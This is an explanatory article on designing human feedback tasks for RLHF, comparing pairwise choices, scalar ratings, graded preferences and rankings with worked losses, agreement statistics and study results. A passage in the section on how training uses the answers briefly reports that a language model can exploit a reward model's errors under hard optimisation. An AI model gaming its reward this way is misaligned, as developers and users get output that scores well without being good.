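# How much to ask of human raters: the trade between detailed feedback and annotator effort in training AI models

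## What does a feedback task ask of a rater, and how can it ask too little or too much?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model so that people rate its output more highly. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user wants. Nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a funny story, so developers show people samples of the model's output, ask them to judge the samples, and train the model on their judgments. These people, called raters, may be crowdworkers, long-term contractors or specialists in a field.

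A feedback task is the unit of a rater's work, and it sets what the rater sees, what question the rater answers, and what form the answer takes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this work is expensive even when raters only choose between two answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract with a data company as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

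*Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback for text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, uses the example of a prompt asking a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Suppose the model produces two answers.

- Answer A: "In 1969 three astronauts flew to the moon in a big rocket. They all walked on it, and they brought some rocks home."
- Answer B: "In July 1969 the Apollo 11 lunar module descended from orbit, and Armstrong and Aldrin spent about two and a half hours walking on the surface."

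A six-year-old could follow A, but it contains a mistake, because Michael Collins stayed in orbit. B is accurate but far too technical. A developer could ask a rater about this pair in at least four ways.

| Form of the task | The rater's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (choose the better answer) | A | How much better A is, and why |
| Scalar ratings (a number for each answer, here 1 to 7) | A: 5; B: 4 | What cost A its two points |
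| Span labels (marks on particular passages) | In A, "They all walked on it": false. In B, "lunar module" and "descended from orbit": too hard | Which fault matters more |
| Critique (the rater's own words) | "A suits a child, but only two of the men walked on the moon. B is correct and much too technical." | A number or a choice that a training program can use directly |

These forms differ in granularity, which is how finely the task divides the judgment. It depends on the size of the text judged, the number of criteria and the number of answer levels. Granularity can matter a lot in a single case. In another illustration by Fernandes and colleagues, a translation system renders a Portuguese sentence about the best food in the world as one about the worst. The whole sentence might still score 0.7. A translator who marks errors would class "worst" as a major accuracy error, and a wrong verb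 form in the same sentence as a minor fluency error.

### How training uses the answers

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the standard procedure in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers collect judgments on sampled outputs, fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that score well. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, predicting how good people would find the answer. It is used instead of raters in the last step because asking a person about every output would be far too slow.

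For pairwise comparisons, the usual link between a rater's choice and the number r is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all the pairs, where A is the answer the rater chose. The loss on a pair is 1.31 if the reward model puts A one point below B, and 0.31 if it puts A one point above.

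The formula uses only the gap between two outputs' rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the result. A single choice gives the direction of the gap, but its size has to be inferred from how consistently raters choose the same way over many similar pairs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a rater who sometimes errs can therefore be more informative than one who never does, because the error rate reflects how close two outputs are, whereas a perfectly reliable rater reveals only their order.

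Scalar ratings need a different loss, usually the squared error, (r(A) − s)², where r(A) is the reward model's prediction for answer A and s is the rater's score. If the rater gives A a 5 and the model predicts 3.5, the loss is 2.25, and training pulls the prediction up towards 5. Because the model learns to match the scores themselves, a habitually harsh rater lowers the target for every answer they score.

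In the reinforcement learning step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation, the language model can learn to exploit its errors under hard optimisation. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense. Training can also magnify a gap in the original judgments if the language model learns to exploit whatever the raters could not record.

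Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe it as a reformulation of the objective that takes the place of reinforcement learning. The loss keeps the Bradley-Terry shape, with the language model's own probabilities where the rewards stood:

−log σ( β [ log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) ] ).

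Here A is again the answer the rater chose, π(A) is the probability that the model in training assigns to it, π₀(A) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. Minimising the loss makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The rater's task is the same, because DPO trains on the same pairwise choices as a reward model.

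None of these losses can take a marked passage or a written sentence as input. A developer who collects span labels or critiques has to find another way to use them in training, and the value of the extra detail depends as much on that method as on the rater.

### Too little and too much

Every feedback task has a signal strength and a burden. Signal strength is how much one completed task narrows down what the model should do, after allowing for errors in the rater's answer. Burden is the time, attention and skill the task requires of the rater. An underspecified task leaves open something the learner needs: the criterion, the size of the difference, or the location of the fault or the reason for it. An overspecified task asks for more than raters can reliably supply or more than the training method uses. Neither "underspecified" nor "overspecified" has a settled meaning in this field. The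 literature usually describes a trade between the richness and efficiency of feedback, terms that suit the form of the answer better than the wording of the question.

The wording of a task can be underspecified in two ways. One is to leave the criterion unstated. If ten raters are asked which answer about the moon landing is "better", those who think of the child will choose A and those who think of the facts will choose B, even if they all work carefully. If they split evenly, the Bradley-Terry loss drives the gap in reward towards zero, and the reward model treats the two answers as equally good, which may be no rater's opinion. The slides of *Lecture 8*, on preference data, list what a single reward number has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the effect of the interface.

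The other problem is an answer format that records too little. Suppose the instructions now tell raters to put suitability for a child first, and all ten choose A. The criterion is clear and they agree completely, but nothing in the data identifies the false sentence in A, so training makes the whole answer more likely, including the mistake. Chaudhari and colleagues give a similar case, in which a rater rejects a humorous story about a certain profession and two named people. Without an explanation, the rater could be objecting to humour in general, to jokes about professions, or to putting individuals into funny stories. One written sentence would settle which rule the rater had in mind, whereas working it out from simple rejections would take many more examples.

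Developers can address an unstated criterion by writing better instructions, and answers that record too little by asking raters for more detail. These remedies overlap a little, because a critique often reveals which criterion the rater had in mind, but the developer learns this only after paying for the judgment.

Overspecification also takes two forms. A rater who has to score twelve qualities from 1 to 100 will produce twelve numbers, but the difference between a 63 and a 66 may mean nothing. In other cases, the rater's judgment is meaningful but the training method discards the detail. Lambert notes that some early work on language models collected preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, then reduced each rating to a choice between the two before training the reward model. A task can also be both overspecified and underspecified.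 A form with twelve undefined scores takes a lot of effort to fill in and still leaves the rater to decide what each score measures.

The first check on whether raters can answer reliably is usually agreement, the share of cases in which different raters give the same answer to the same task. Kappa corrects that share for chance, as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. Kaufmann and colleagues cite two early projects on language models in which researchers judged outputs alongside the raters. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four outputs, and about 73% of the time when choosing between two. If every option is equally likely by chance, kappa is nearly the same in both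 projects, at about 0.47 in the first and 0.46 in the second.

Raters may disagree for several reasons, and low agreement alone doesn't show which one applies. Fernandes and colleagues list unclear tasks or criteria, underqualified raters, real subjectivity and texts that allow several readings. High agreement doesn't prove that a task is good either, as the example of the ten raters who all chose A shows.

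### What extra detail costs

A simple piece of accounting covers most of what follows on cost:

time per task = reading time + answering time  
number of tasks = budget / time per task

Reading time includes understanding and checking the material. Answering time covers deciding on an answer and recording it. The budget is in hours of rater time, so a budget given in money needs to be divided by the hourly cost of a rater.

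Asking raters for more detail reduces the number of tasks they can complete, and the proportional loss is larger when the outputs are quick to read. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of rater time and wants to replace a simple choice, which takes 10 seconds to answer, with a choice plus some scores and marks, which takes 60. If the two outputs are long reports that together take five minutes to read, the time per task rises from 310 seconds to 360, and the number of tasks falls from about 1,160 to 1,000, a loss of 14%. If they are short replies that together take 20 seconds to read, the time per task rises from 30 seconds to 80, and the number of tasks falls from 12,000 to 4,500, a loss of more than 60%.

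Some tasks are designed to reduce the time raters spend on context for each judgment. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which raters chose from a larger set of outputs for each prompt, which spreads that time over more alternatives. They also describe a method from outside language modelling in which raters judged an agent's individual steps in batches from the same episode, so they already knew the context.

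The accounting is only a first approximation. Comparisons are often faster than scores, and written reasons can take several times longer than a choice, but answering time also varies with the material. Chaudhari and colleagues note that raters can spend a long time on one comparison when the two outputs are nearly alike. Counting seconds also leaves out skill and fatigue, which are part of the burden and affect how many of the answers can be trusted.

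### Is the trade unavoidable?

Casper and colleagues consider the trade-off between the richness and efficiency of feedback a fundamental problem of RLHF, because "richer annotations require more effort". They call a problem fundamental if solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF, and tractable if better practice within RLHF could solve it. They base their view of the trade-off on a review of the main types of feedback.

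In their account, comparisons lack precise information about how strong a preference is, which can lead a model to the wrong behaviour. For example, raters might always value a plain kind of answer at 1, and value an ambitious kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merit. The ambitious kind averages 4, but the plain kind wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model will score the plain kind higher, by about 0.4.

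Scalar ratings can express that difference, but they take more effort than comparisons. People often do not know how to put a number on success, raters are less consistent with one another, and the order of presentation biases the scores. Coarser scales make collection simpler, but when common modelling assumptions fail, a model can learn the reverse of the true ranking from them. Sorting outputs into ready-made categories takes little effort but fails when the category the rater wants is not on the list. Corrections, in which the rater repairs the output, take a lot of effort and depend on the rater's skill. Free language carries the most information per judgment, but Casper and colleagues object mainly that imprecise speech and cultural differences make it hard to turn into a reward.

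Of these objections, only effort is inherent in collecting richer answers. Poor calibration is a problem of reliability, and the difficulty with language lies in the learning method, which may improve without any change in what raters do. The objection from effort also doesn't settle how much is too much. Fifty extra seconds is a small addition after five minutes of reading. How much a model learns from a type of feedback also depends on the rater. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Ghosal and colleagues, which found that demonstrations of the desired behaviour taught a model more than comparisons did when people were highly reliable, but that comparisons were the better choice when people were less so.

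## Is it better to ask for a score or a comparison?

Scalar ratings seem to include all the information in a pairwise comparison, and more. If a rater gives two answers a 5 and a 4, we can tell which one they preferred, but we couldn't recover the scores from the preference alone. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. Turning scores into an order is a form of processing, so comparisons should at best equal scores and will usually do worse.

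Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set out this argument and explained why it fails for people. The inequality covers only comparisons derived from existing scores, not those a person makes afresh with both items in view. A rater might guess that two strangers in photographs are 38 and 41 and get the order wrong, yet see at once who is older when the photographs are side by side. If people do not compare by scoring each item and subtracting, the two formats have different errors, and only an experiment can show which errors are smaller.

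Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give each item a number or to choose between pairs of the same items. They then turned the numbers into an order by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had true answers. The other two, on advertising taglines and search results, did not, so the researchers measured error in those as the share of answers on which workers disagreed with one another.

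*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a later paper by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), reports the same experiments with some different figures. The table gives the 2015 figures, with the 2014 figures in brackets where they differ. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task (number of items) | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Time, comparisons | Time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
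| Areas of circles (25) | 6% | 17% (18%) | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs (10) | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities (16) | 17% | 20% (46%) | 84 s | 144 s (305 s) |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs (8) | 40% | 42% (46%) | 316 s (144 s) | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes (10) | 20% | 29% (31%) | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines (10) | 44% (29%) | 42% (31%) | 251 s | 342 s |
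| Relevance of search results (20) | 31% (22%) | 35% (27%) | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks in the 2014 figures and in six of them in the 2015 figures. The advantage is large and stable for circles and piano notes, where workers judge a single physical quantity, and small for spelling. For taglines, which workers judged on originality, clarity and relevance together, comparisons had the lower error in the 2014 figures but the higher error in the 2015 figures. Of the seven tasks, judging taglines is the most like judging a language model's writing.

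The difference in speed is harder to interpret because the two versions of a task may have contained different numbers of questions. Ten faces require ten scores but only five comparisons if each face appears once. In that case, workers spent 7.0 seconds on a score and 6.2 on a comparison, which is nearly the same. For distances and piano notes, we can work out the minimum number of pairs, because Shah and colleagues later used the comparisons to estimate a value for every item. That requires the pairs to link all the items, directly or through a chain. Linking 16 items takes at least 15 pairs, and linking 10 takes at least 9. If every worker saw the same pairs, a comparison of distances took at most 5.6 seconds, against 9.0 for a score, and a comparison of notes took at most 7.3 seconds, against 13.4. Comparisons were therefore probably quicker per answer on those two tasks. However, none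 of this material took long to read, so the proportional saving would be smaller with long answers.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test of whether the same winning probabilities could have produced two sets of comparisons. The test uses counts of how often each item beat each other item, and it needs no theory of how quality leads to choice. On real data, it showed a significant difference between comparisons that people made directly and comparisons derived from their scores. That supports the view that people don't compare items by scoring each one, though the test doesn't show whether comparing or scoring is more accurate.

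### How much less noisy must a comparison be?

A comparison with two possible results carries at most one bit of information, whereas a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Comparisons may therefore not be the better choice even if they have a lower error per answer. Shah and colleagues analyzed the case where a developer pools many answers to estimate the quality of every item.

Suppose there are d items, each with a true quality, and raters make n judgments spread evenly over them. In the model for scores, each score is the item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c (c for cardinal). The model for comparisons adds a random error with standard deviation σ_o (o for ordinal) to the true gap in quality between two items, and the sign of the result determines which item the rater chooses. Both errors are normally distributed. The comparison model is called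 the Thurstone model, and it is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Here σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function from the previous section.

The theorem concerns the risk per item, meaning the expected squared error of the best possible method of estimation in the case least favourable to it. For scores, once n is large enough,

risk per item = d σ_c² / n.

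This is the ordinary rule for averages. Each item receives n/d scores, and averaging k independent scores divides the variance by k. With 100 items, 1,000 scores and σ_c = 1, each item gets ten scores and the risk is 0.1. For comparisons the theorem gives only a range:

0.0008 κ × d σ_o² / n ≤ risk per item ≤ (5 / κ²) × d σ_o² / n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)). Qualities are centred on zero, since only the gaps between them matter. B is the furthest that any item may lie from zero, so 2B is the largest possible gap between two items. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. So κ is the chance that a rater correctly picks the better of two items separated by that largest gap, multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one, and it is never more than 0.25.

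Both formulas contain the ratio d/n, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Which format gives the smaller risk therefore depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on the number of items or judgments. Comparisons give the smaller risk if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores.

The theorem barely narrows down what "sufficiently" means. If B = 1 and σ_o = 1, then κ is about 0.022, and the risk for comparisons lies between 0.000018 and roughly 10,100 times d/n. Scores are certain to be better only if σ_c is below about 0.004, and comparisons only if it is above about 100, on a scale where true quality runs from −1 to 1. Practically any real group of raters falls between those limits. In 2015 Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to future work.

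With comparisons, too, less noise is better only up to a point. As σ_o shrinks, κ falls towards zero and the upper bound grows, which matches Kaufmann and colleagues' point about raters who never err.

The error rates in the table can't be used directly in these formulas either. An order derived from two scores contains the errors of both, so if those errors are independent, its noise is √2 σ_c. A lower error rate for direct comparisons therefore shows only that σ_o is below √2 σ_c, and σ_o could still be above σ_c. The theorem is also stated in terms of the number of judgments, n, whereas a developer pays for time. In a fixed number of hours, n is larger for the quicker format, so the constants should be compared with the noise variance multiplied by the time per judgment. A comparison that takes half as long as a score can have twice the noise variance and still give the same product.

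Because the bounds are loose, Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a small sample in each format on items with known answers and measuring the noise. They also tested the whole procedure on three of their tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated every item's value from those workers' answers, and repeated this 100 times. After rescaling, the average squared error for distances was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 from comparisons and 0.508 from scores. For spelling, where the two formats had been about equally noisy, scores did very slightly better, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. Even for spelling, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.277 from comparisons and 0.129 from scores. A developer who only needs to know which outputs are better therefore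 has a stronger reason to ask for comparisons than one who needs to know how good they are.

A developer who collects comparisons also has to choose which items to pair. In the 2015 analysis by Shah and colleagues, total squared error grows with the square of the number of items when the pairs are spread evenly over all combinations. It grows at least with the cube if raters compare the items only in a chain, each with the next, or if a single comparison joins two large groups of items. In RLHF, raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no comparison joins answers to different prompts, and only the reward model's ability to generalise puts them on a common scale.

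### Do the two formats favour the same answers?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, put both questions to raters of language-model output. A small open model, Alpaca-7B, wrote five answers to each instruction. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, as a separate task, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. In both tasks the guidance named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and left room for the rater's own judgment. The researchers then converted the ratings into an order and checked it against the direct comparisons for 500 pairs. The two disagreed in 59.4% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but in its tables that figure belongs to GPT-3.5, a language model that the researchers used as a second judge.)

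Each pair has three possible results, so agreement below 50% is not necessarily worse than chance. Most of the mismatches involve a tie. The table shows the share of all pairs in each combination of results.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings favour the first | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings favour the second | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

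In 27.5% of pairs, the ratings were tied but the comparison had a winner. In another 17.5%, the comparison was tied but the ratings had a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, and where both gave a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Whole-number scores make ties very likely, because a rater who would place one answer at 6.4 and another at 5.6 has to give both a 6. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left only 5, 6 and 7 to separate them.

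Even with ties explained, the agreement is weak. Two unrelated formats with the same row and column totals would match in 33% of pairs, so kappa is only about 0.11. But raters who use a single format don't agree well on such answers either. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth rater's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, gave half credit when only one side called the pair equal, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons would agree about 63% of the time. The two checks differ in design, but they suggest that much of the inconsistency is ordinary disagreement about close calls and would have appeared even with a single format. The pairs on which the formats disagreed were indeed closer in quality, and raters were more often split over them.

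In some cases, the format seems to have changed what raters paid attention to. For one instruction, raters who compared two answers preferred the second because it was dense and found the first dull. Raters who scored the answers one at a time marked the second down heavily for being dense and not following the instruction, and gave the first an average score.

Bansal and colleagues also examined how the feedback format affects a finished system. They had too little human feedback to train on, so they trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on 46,500 comparisons from it. Each system generated 64 answers to a new instruction and kept the one with the highest reward. Human raters then judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model on 553 instructions. When the raters made comparisons, the system trained on comparisons had a win rate 11.2 points above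 plain Alpaca's, and the system trained on ratings had one 5.3 points above. When the raters gave scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the system trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. Each evaluation format therefore favoured the system trained on that format.

The lead of 0.7 points is about four instructions out of 553, which could easily be chance, while the lead of 5.9 points is harder to dismiss. The safer reading is that training on comparisons showed a benefit when the evaluation also used comparisons, but no detectable benefit when it used scores. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format could therefore overestimate the improvement. Because the training feedback came from a language model, the experiment is at best indirect evidence about human labels.

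It also shows that comparisons can cost more than the time per judgment suggests, because more of them are needed. Five responses to an instruction need five ratings but form ten pairs. The comparisons from GPT-3.5 cost $600 and the ratings $150, partly because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders.

### Differences in how raters use a scale

Many of the arguments for comparisons concern calibration, the way a particular rater matches numbers to quality. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how much calibration varied among 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, whose judgments make up a dataset called PPaint. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score an expert gave ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the proportion of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts differed this much even though they had all studied reference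 paintings that illustrated the levels of the scale and could look at them again at any time.

The usual way to keep such habits out of a reward model is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A 3 then counts as above average from the expert who averages 2.30 and below average from the one who averages 3.65. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) applied this to ratings of machine translations. Agreement rose from 0.231 to 0.282 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. The correction assumes that raters have seen material of similar quality. If one rater receives the worst outputs, standardising will wrongly raise their scores.

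A comparison cancels out a rater's harshness without any correction, because a harsh rater marks both items down equally. Other differences between raters remain. In PPaint, individual experts called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, so they differed in how large a gap they needed before choosing.

PPaint comes closest in this literature to a matched test, because the same experts scored and compared the same paintings. The 150 paintings fall into three categories of 50, with five experts for each category. Each expert scored every painting in their category on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, for a total of 3,750 ratings. Each then compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in that category on the same five qualities, with ties allowed, for a total of 45,900 preferences.

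Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how closely the five rankings in a category agreed. To rank items from preferences, they used Elo, a method from chess that raises an item's estimated strength after a win and lowers it after a loss. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

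This gap arises partly because 50 paintings have to share five scores, so a ranking based on ratings has many ties, especially for an expert who mostly uses 1 and 5. Comparisons also provide more evidence about each painting. Each one appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons, whose errors partly cancel, but received only one score from that expert. Harshness cannot explain the gap, because taking a point off all of an expert's scores leaves that expert's ranking unchanged.

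Zhao and colleagues included a control that they describe as equalising the number of judgments. They converted the ratings into wins and ties on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement pair by pair, without building any rankings. Experts still agreed more on preferences than on ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.373 for preferences and 0.306 for ratings, and all five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs for preferences and 28.7% for ratings. This control deals well with the objection about averaging, because it compares each preference with a single pair of scores. But it doesn't equalise the work, because for each quality an expert made 612 choices when giving preferences and gave only 50 scores when rating.

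The 15 experts spent about 108 hours in total on the preferences and 7 hours on the ratings. A single comparison was not clearly quicker than a single rating. An expert's median time was between 21 and 28 seconds for a pair and between 12 and 46 seconds for a painting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that preferences extract more stable information per expert, because the ranking from one expert's preferences correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five, not far below the 0.910 that three experts reached with ratings. Per hour, however, ratings did better by the same figures. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours on average, while three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total. The correlations are with each format's own final ranking, so they measure stability and not accuracy, but they give no reason to think that comparisons produced a stable order in less time.

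The experts also gave all their ratings first and made their comparisons after a two-day break, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have had some effect.

A few reliable ratings were enough to supply the scale for the final scores. Comparisons within a category produce an order in arbitrary units, so they cannot show whether the best landscape is as good as the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose a few paintings in each group as fixed points, up to two at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, on whose ratings the experts had closely agreed. Comparisons determined the order of the rest, and a single curve, fitted to the fixed points from all the groups, converted the results to the 1 to 5 scale. To check this, they estimated the scores by two statistical methods. The results differed by an average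 of 0.157 of a point with the fixed points and 0.282 without them, although the two methods agreed almost perfectly on the order either way.

### Translation, where comparisons had no advantage

Kreutzer and colleagues reached a different result with text. They asked 16 university students to rate 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale, and 14 others to choose between the same translations arranged in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. All were fluent in both languages. Agreement between raters was almost the same for ratings (0.231) and comparisons (0.239), and somewhat higher, at 0.282, for standardised ratings. When items were repeated, students were more consistent in their comparisons (0.51) than in their ratings (0.40), but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. The students found comparing slightly easier than rating.

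*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites much more striking figures from the same study, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. The researchers calculated these after removing the least consistent students, which left 8 of the 16 who rated and 5 of the 14 who compared. Because the cut-off was different for each group, the figures are better evidence of the value of screening raters than of how the two formats compare.

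The reward model trained on ratings was also better in this study than the one trained on comparisons. Its predictions correlated more strongly with an independent measure of translation quality, at 0.22 against 0.13. When Kreutzer and colleagues used the reward models to improve a translation system, its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. They link this advantage to the reliability of the standardised ratings. But they also ran the experiment with simulated feedback computed from reference translations, which contains no human error, and the scores were almost the same, at 28.2 with ratings and 27.8 with comparisons. Since the gap remains without human raters, reliability is unlikely to be the main cause. A more likely explanation is that 800 scores contain more information than 400 choices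 about the same texts.

The conflict with the Mechanical Turk results may come partly from the kind of judgment involved. People have little practice in putting a number on the pitch of a note or the area of a circle, and they don't have to when they compare two side by side. A five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good" is easier to use. The students found it hard to weigh different types of error against each other when rating, and raters still have to do this when they compare two translations with different faults. The tagline results fit this pattern, since workers also had to weigh several qualities and comparisons showed no reliable advantage. PPaint fits less well because preferences tended to help most on the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, although its judges were specialists with written criteria for each quality.

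Similarity between the outputs matters too. The students had the most trouble choosing between translations that were similar or equally bad, and a "no preference" answer didn't show whether both were good or both were poor. Similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately selected pairs that differed considerably on an automatic measure of quality.

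The studies also differed in how many distinct pairs each item appeared in. Each translation appeared in only one, while each painting in PPaint appeared in about 24, so only the experts' rankings could benefit from averaging over many different pairings. Kreutzer and colleagues, however, could standardise the ratings because each student had judged a large and similar set of translations. A developer can't make that correction when each rater scores only a handful of unrelated outputs, so the case for comparisons is stronger in that situation.

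The students' results also don't show that five-point ratings are reliable in general. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of an online shop, covering about 70,000 translated product titles. A translation system failed to learn from them, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. The students also used a five-point scale, and 800 rated translations were enough to produce an improvement.

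## What do graded preferences and rankings add to a simple choice?

A rater who picks the better of two answers usually knows more than the choice records. A graded preference also records how much better the chosen answer is. For a ranking, the rater reads more answers, such as four instead of two, and puts them all in order.

Information theory offers a way to compare these formats. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose either of two outputs is equally likely to be the better one, and a rater picks it with probability q. One choice then carries

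1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H(q) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the choice. A choice carries 0.03 bits if the rater is right 60% of the time, 0.12 bits at 70%, 0.28 at 80% and 0.53 at 90%. One choice at 80% therefore carries as much information as nine or ten at 60%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each pair had one right answer and the raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each rater would be right about 84% of the time, which gives 0.36 bits per choice.

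Suppose raters also say whether the chosen answer is clearly or slightly better, and that these cases are equally common. A simple choice that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits of information, and a label that is right 70% of the time adds 0.12, for a total of 0.40. But if the extra question distracts raters enough to lower the accuracy of the choice to 70%, the total falls to 0.24, less than the simple choice alone. Better instructions that raised the accuracy of the simple choice from 80% to 85% would add 0.11 bits, nearly as much as the label, without asking raters for anything more.

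### Rankings

Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, which raises the limit to 18.5 bits. A ranking also gives a winner for every pair of answers, with 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. A reward model can train on those pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Ranking four answers gives six pairs, but together they carry at most 4.6 bits, whereas six separate choices could carry up to six. The pairs aren't independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Of the 64 possible sets of results for the six pairs, only 24 form a consistent order. With nine answers, the limit falls to about half a bit per pair. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If a rater overlooks a false claim in the worst of four answers and ranks that answer first, three of the six pairs are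 wrong.

Ranking mostly saves reading. A rater reads four answers to produce six pairs, while six separate comparisons would require twelve readings. Ranking saves less judgment. Sorting four answers by comparing two at a time can take five comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19.

OpenAI used rankings to speed up collection. Its team of about 40 contractors saw four to nine answers to each prompt. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs of answers.

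When the researchers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so shuffling can lead to eight separate updates on the same text, much as if the model had gone through the data eight times. The researchers therefore kept all the pairs from one ranking together in the same training batch and averaged their losses:

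loss for one ranking = −(1 / number of pairs) × the sum of log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all pairs in which A ranks above B,

where σ is again the logistic function. Suppose a rater ranks three answers A, B, C, and the reward model currently gives them 1, 2 and 0. The pair A and B, which the model has in the wrong order, has a loss of 1.31. The other two have losses of 0.31 and 0.13, and the average is 0.58. All three pairs then contribute to a single update. This stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on new comparisons. It also saved computation, because the reward model scores each of nine answers once instead of eight times.

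Lambert points out that averaging also keeps prompts with more answers from dominating the loss just because they produce more pairs. But a ranking of nine answers then has the same weight as a ranking of four, even though it can contain four times as much information.

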